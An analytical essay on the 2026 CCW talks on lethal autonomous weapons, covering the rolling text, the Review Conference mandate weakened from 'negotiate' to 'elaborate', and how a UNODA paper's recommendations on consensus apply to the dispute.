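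Human Rights Watch, one of the critics, agrees that the first five paragraphs of Box III largely repeat existing law, but sees this as the reason to add rules specific to autonomous weapons.

Even restating the law was contentious. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said on 4 September that it understood each "must" in the text as binding a state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript. Other states can disagree with these readings, but the wording does not clearly exclude them.

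Flexible wording has the practical advantage of keeping the military powers in the agreement. France and Portugal reminded delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty, and France said delegates could refine the elements later. In October 2025, Liu thought the group might well fail to reach consensus (*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025), but it did reach consensus, on a thinner text.

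### A sufficient basis for negotiations

A year earlier, in September 2025, Brazil had read out a statement for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate. It called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations", although the text was still a work in progress. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the statement and puts the number of supporting states at more than 70 by September 2026. The group came from different regions and included Angola, Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria, according to Reaching Critical Will. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the Convention's 128 parties among the supporters.

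These states endorsed a text that was still changing, so their support for the May 2025 version does not prove they were happy with the final one. But the critics did not withdraw their support for negotiations when paragraphs were cut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final report falls short of the group's progress but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the Review Conference did not agree in November on a mandate to negotiate one.

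## Ebo's paper on consensus and the Review Conference of November 2026

In February 2026, UNODA published *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, which Ebo wrote with Katherine Prizeman, a UNODA political affairs officer. The paper covers talks on nuclear and conventional weapons since 1978. Only one sentence in it concerns LAWS, but in a single week at the Review Conference that November, the CCW states ran into most of the problems the paper discusses.

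The preface states that the case studies "do not imply approval or disapproval of positions taken by States", a disclaimer that two serving UN officials could hardly have left out. The paper's account of how some governments left a blocked forum and wrote a treaty elsewhere is therefore not necessarily a recommendation to do the same.

### Consensus without agreement

Ebo and Prizeman take the usual definition of consensus from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Unlike unanimity, consensus allows a state to let a text pass while disliking most of it.

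A state that joins a consensus despite reservations can put them on record. In 2013, for example, France and Britain joined the consensus on a resolution about disarmament and development, then explained that they doubted the "symbiotic" relationship it described. A state can go further and dissociate itself from a text, which means letting it pass but declaring that it does not consider itself bound by some or all of it. The United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN report on information security in July 2025, objecting to references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. One risk, according to the paper, is that states will accept only the commitments they like. Diplomats are also less likely to reuse wording from such a text as "agreed language" in later talks.

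By this definition, the expert group's report of September 2026 was a normal consensus, even though Türkiye put a very narrow reading of it on record. The title of Sari's commentary at EJIL: Talk! ends with the question "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Ebo and Prizeman could have answered yes.

### The complaint about vetoes and the ways around them

Consensus becomes a problem when a state objects. Mexico told the General Assembly's First Committee in 2024 that consensus had become a "veto power", and Canada has complained of "de facto vetoes" in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Ebo and Prizeman add that other states can "hide behind" a single objecting delegation, which makes the opposition look smaller than it is.

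Several of their cases end with a vote in the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. In 1996, Australia took the nuclear test-ban treaty to the Assembly after the Conference on Disarmament could not adopt it. The Arms Trade Treaty followed a similar route. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text in March 2013. Some delegations argued that the overwhelming support for it still amounted to consensus, but the president of the conference ruled that it did not. Supporters then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

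Supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons went further by choosing a forum with voting from the start. They adopted the treaty in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. The treaty's members have since taken all their decisions by consensus, although their rules allow votes. One vote evidently need not end the practice of consensus. In the UN programme on illicit small arms, two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition in 2018 and the conference voted on them, but later meetings also returned to consensus.

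Ebo and Prizeman write that consensus in the CCW has helped bring in a wide range of states, including militarily significant ones, but has made substantive progress difficult. In their sentence on LAWS, they note that states sceptical of new rules have engaged in the expert group, which could be an example of either effect. They do not discuss the rolling text or say whether there should be a treaty on LAWS.

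They also recall that frustration with the CCW helped to produce the separate treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. They date the first CCW Review Conference to 1980, the year of the Convention itself, but it opened in 1995. The correct date fits their account better, because Canada started the landmine process soon after that conference failed to agree on a comprehensive ban.

### What Ebo and Prizeman recommend

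The authors expect consensus to survive and want states to apply it more flexibly, as "a foundational principle, not an immovable obstacle". They suggest that states discuss how the rule has evolved and consider requiring consensus on substance but not on procedure, especially when procedural disputes prevent discussion from starting. States might also keep requiring consensus for outcomes that governments must implement at home but accept a lower threshold for political declarations. A state considering dissociation could distinguish what is fundamental to the subject from what is tangential.

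Their boldest advice is that a text with broad majority support may be worth pursuing when consensus would produce only a "lowest common denominator" result. They would also consider how many states abstained, and which ones. In a footnote, they suggest that flexible procedures could suit some norms of humanitarian law, but that rules on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them.

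### The positions before the conference

Governments came to Geneva with very different plans for the expert group. The fullest account is a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which compares the proposals with the final document.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
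| Elmer Schialer of Peru, committee chair | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states wanted to settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of discussing them all again. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer, who was due to chair the committee on the mandate, circulated his compromise on 23 October.

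In its working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. These are serious arguments for non-binding guidance on good practice, but they are weaker for a non-binding ban, because a government can drop such a commitment as quickly as it adopted it.

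A year earlier, in resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had asked the CCW states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, its First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Britain did not back a separate call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

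Halfway through the conference, a campaign tally had reached 98 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is well below 163, but only 128 states belong to the Convention. According to the Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduces, nearly 100 states spoke in favour of binding negotiations, so a large majority clearly wanted them.

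### A week without an agenda

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over who could speak. Russia blocked the agenda, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had done the same the week before at two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols, which ended without adopting their agendas.

Russia's main target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Løvold (2026) describes Russia's terms from the earlier meetings in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Observers could speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and the segment would stop if any state party reported a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected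 that one delegation would be taking over powers of the conference president. The United States also criticised the conditions.

The states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document records this without naming the objectors. The states also failed to agree on the introductory part of a final declaration or to formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working, which is a large part of a review conference's purpose. But they did discuss LAWS and adopt a mandate.

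### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the account relies partly on delegates' descriptions of closed meetings. It is probably more reliable on the sequence of drafts than on motives.

A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which usually means that delegations disagree about the wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". A draft on Friday proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols.

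Overnight, the supporters of a treaty gave up more and more of their wording. Instead of a protocol, they first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then they gave up the presumption. At about two in the morning, the text still required the group to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The head of the Russian delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

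The talks ended just before five on Saturday, 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting. Russia's refusal was the immediate obstacle, but other states might not have accepted a treaty mandate either. The United States had proposed a non-binding document two weeks earlier, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to American, Russian and Israeli opposition. This looks like a good example of how states can use a single objector to hide their own opposition.

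### The mandate and the reactions

The group must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose nature the decision leaves open. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument should specify the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to LAWS and how states can implement them. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the 2028 meeting of the parties, the group must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

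This goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group only worked out elements. The conference also endorsed the elements agreed in September and added a full-time post to the Convention's support unit. The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. But it adopts its report by consensus, so a single state can block a recommendation for a protocol. If the group does recommend one, a state can still object when the parties meet in 2028. The next review conference is not due until 2031.

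Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, given Guterres's hope for a binding deal in 2026. Her comments appear in an Associated Press story that ABC News published as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the large majority supporting negotiations had sent a strong signal. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

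The optimists are right that the group now has an instrument to write. But the dispute over whether new law is needed is now part of its mandate, so the group will have to argue about it before or during drafting.

### Testing the recommendations against an objector

At any point that week, Russia could have dissociated itself from the text by letting "negotiate" pass and declaring that it did not consider itself bound, as it did with a UN framework on managing ammunition. The working group on ammunition recorded that it had adopted its report "without a vote" instead of "by consensus", and Russia later abstained on the General Assembly resolution that established the framework. Objecting there would probably have gained Russia little, because the Assembly could vote anyway, whereas in Geneva an objection was enough to change the text. Dissociation is voluntary, and other states cannot require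 an objecting state to choose it.

Separating fundamental points from tangential ones would not have helped either, at least on the final night, because the decision was entirely about whether to negotiate. The distinction fits the quarrel over EU speaking rights much better, since that quarrel had nothing to do with LAWS.

Majority voting on procedure would have settled that dispute on the first morning, but the states would have had to write it into the rules of procedure, and Russia's objection prevented them from adopting any rules at all. It is hard to see when they could introduce such a reform, because it would need a quieter time when no state expects to lose the next vote.

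Even then, states would disagree about which decisions were procedural. A mandate to negotiate does not oblige any state to accept the resulting treaty, so its supporters could reasonably call it procedural. Russia could reply that agreeing to the mandate means accepting that existing law is insufficient, which is the main point in dispute. Ebo and Prizeman seem aware of the problem, since they recommend the distinction only where states can draw it meaningfully.

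A lower threshold for political declarations would have helped the majority's opponents by making it easier to adopt the non-binding document that the United States wanted. A protocol would still have needed consensus, because governments would have to implement it at home.

The paper's remaining advice is to prefer a majority text to a very weak consensus. The conference could not vote, so the treaty's supporters could have followed this advice only by taking the subject elsewhere. Any one of them, like any opponent, could have rejected the last draft and let the expert group's mandate lapse. The supporters presumably thought that a weak process was better than none, or doubted that enough states would follow them.

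### The case for keeping consensus

Military powers stay in the Geneva talks partly because nobody can outvote them there. In September, Russia and the United States did not block a text that at least recommended some limits on how armies use lethal autonomous weapons. A forum that decides by majority vote could have adopted stronger language, but probably without those two countries.

Japan made this argument in its 2024 submission to the UN, according to 日本時事新聞. It wanted "effective rules" made by consensus, with the participation of states that have advanced technology. If Japan joined a treaty that China, North Korea and Russia stayed out of, it would accept limits that its neighbours did not. The First Committee vote illustrates the concern, since several of the leading military powers voted against or abstained. Ebo and Prizeman advise looking at who abstains, and on that basis the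 163 votes in favour are less impressive than they first appear.

Still, the argument proves less than its supporters suggest, because consensus lets the military powers shape or block a text but does not oblige them to follow it. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have allowed the negotiations, let the protocol pass and never ratified it. Only 111 of the 128 CCW parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026.

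The drawbacks of keeping every state in the talks can also outweigh the benefits. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted from an aspiration to "a requirement without which action is impossible". A state that is content with no agreement then has the strongest bargaining position, because it loses nothing from delay.

### The case for going elsewhere

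The General Assembly could convene a negotiating conference that allows votes, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty took a quicker route, which is not yet available for LAWS. Supporters of that treaty had a finished text to put to a vote, while the September elements are a thin list that avoids the main disputes. A conference would have to settle what to prohibit, including whether to ban weapons that target people.

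The other possibility is a process outside the UN. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare one modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. The landmine negotiators met in Oslo in 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Organisers of such a process can invite willing states and move fast, but they need a government prepared to lead and pay for it. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty.

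Ebo and Prizeman's footnote gives this option some support. Rules on how armies may use autonomous weapons belong to humanitarian law, where the authors think flexible procedures could work. Many countries can also build or buy such weapons, so a treaty among willing states would limit some existing arsenals, unlike a nuclear ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined. But an army that expects to face autonomous weapons may be reluctant to give up its own, and a ban without the main producers would do little to protect people in the wars those producers fight or supply.

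States that don't support a treaty at first can still join it later, though. China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and joined it in 2020. It also abstained in October 2026 on the resolution about LAWS, so it might eventually join a treaty adopted by vote. A similar change by Russia or the United States seems much less likely in the next few years.

Governments could let the expert group meet in March 2027 while drafting stronger rules in another forum, and bring those rules back to Geneva if the politics improved. Sceptical states might use the second process as a reason to do less in the expert group, though judging by the November conference, they already do very little.
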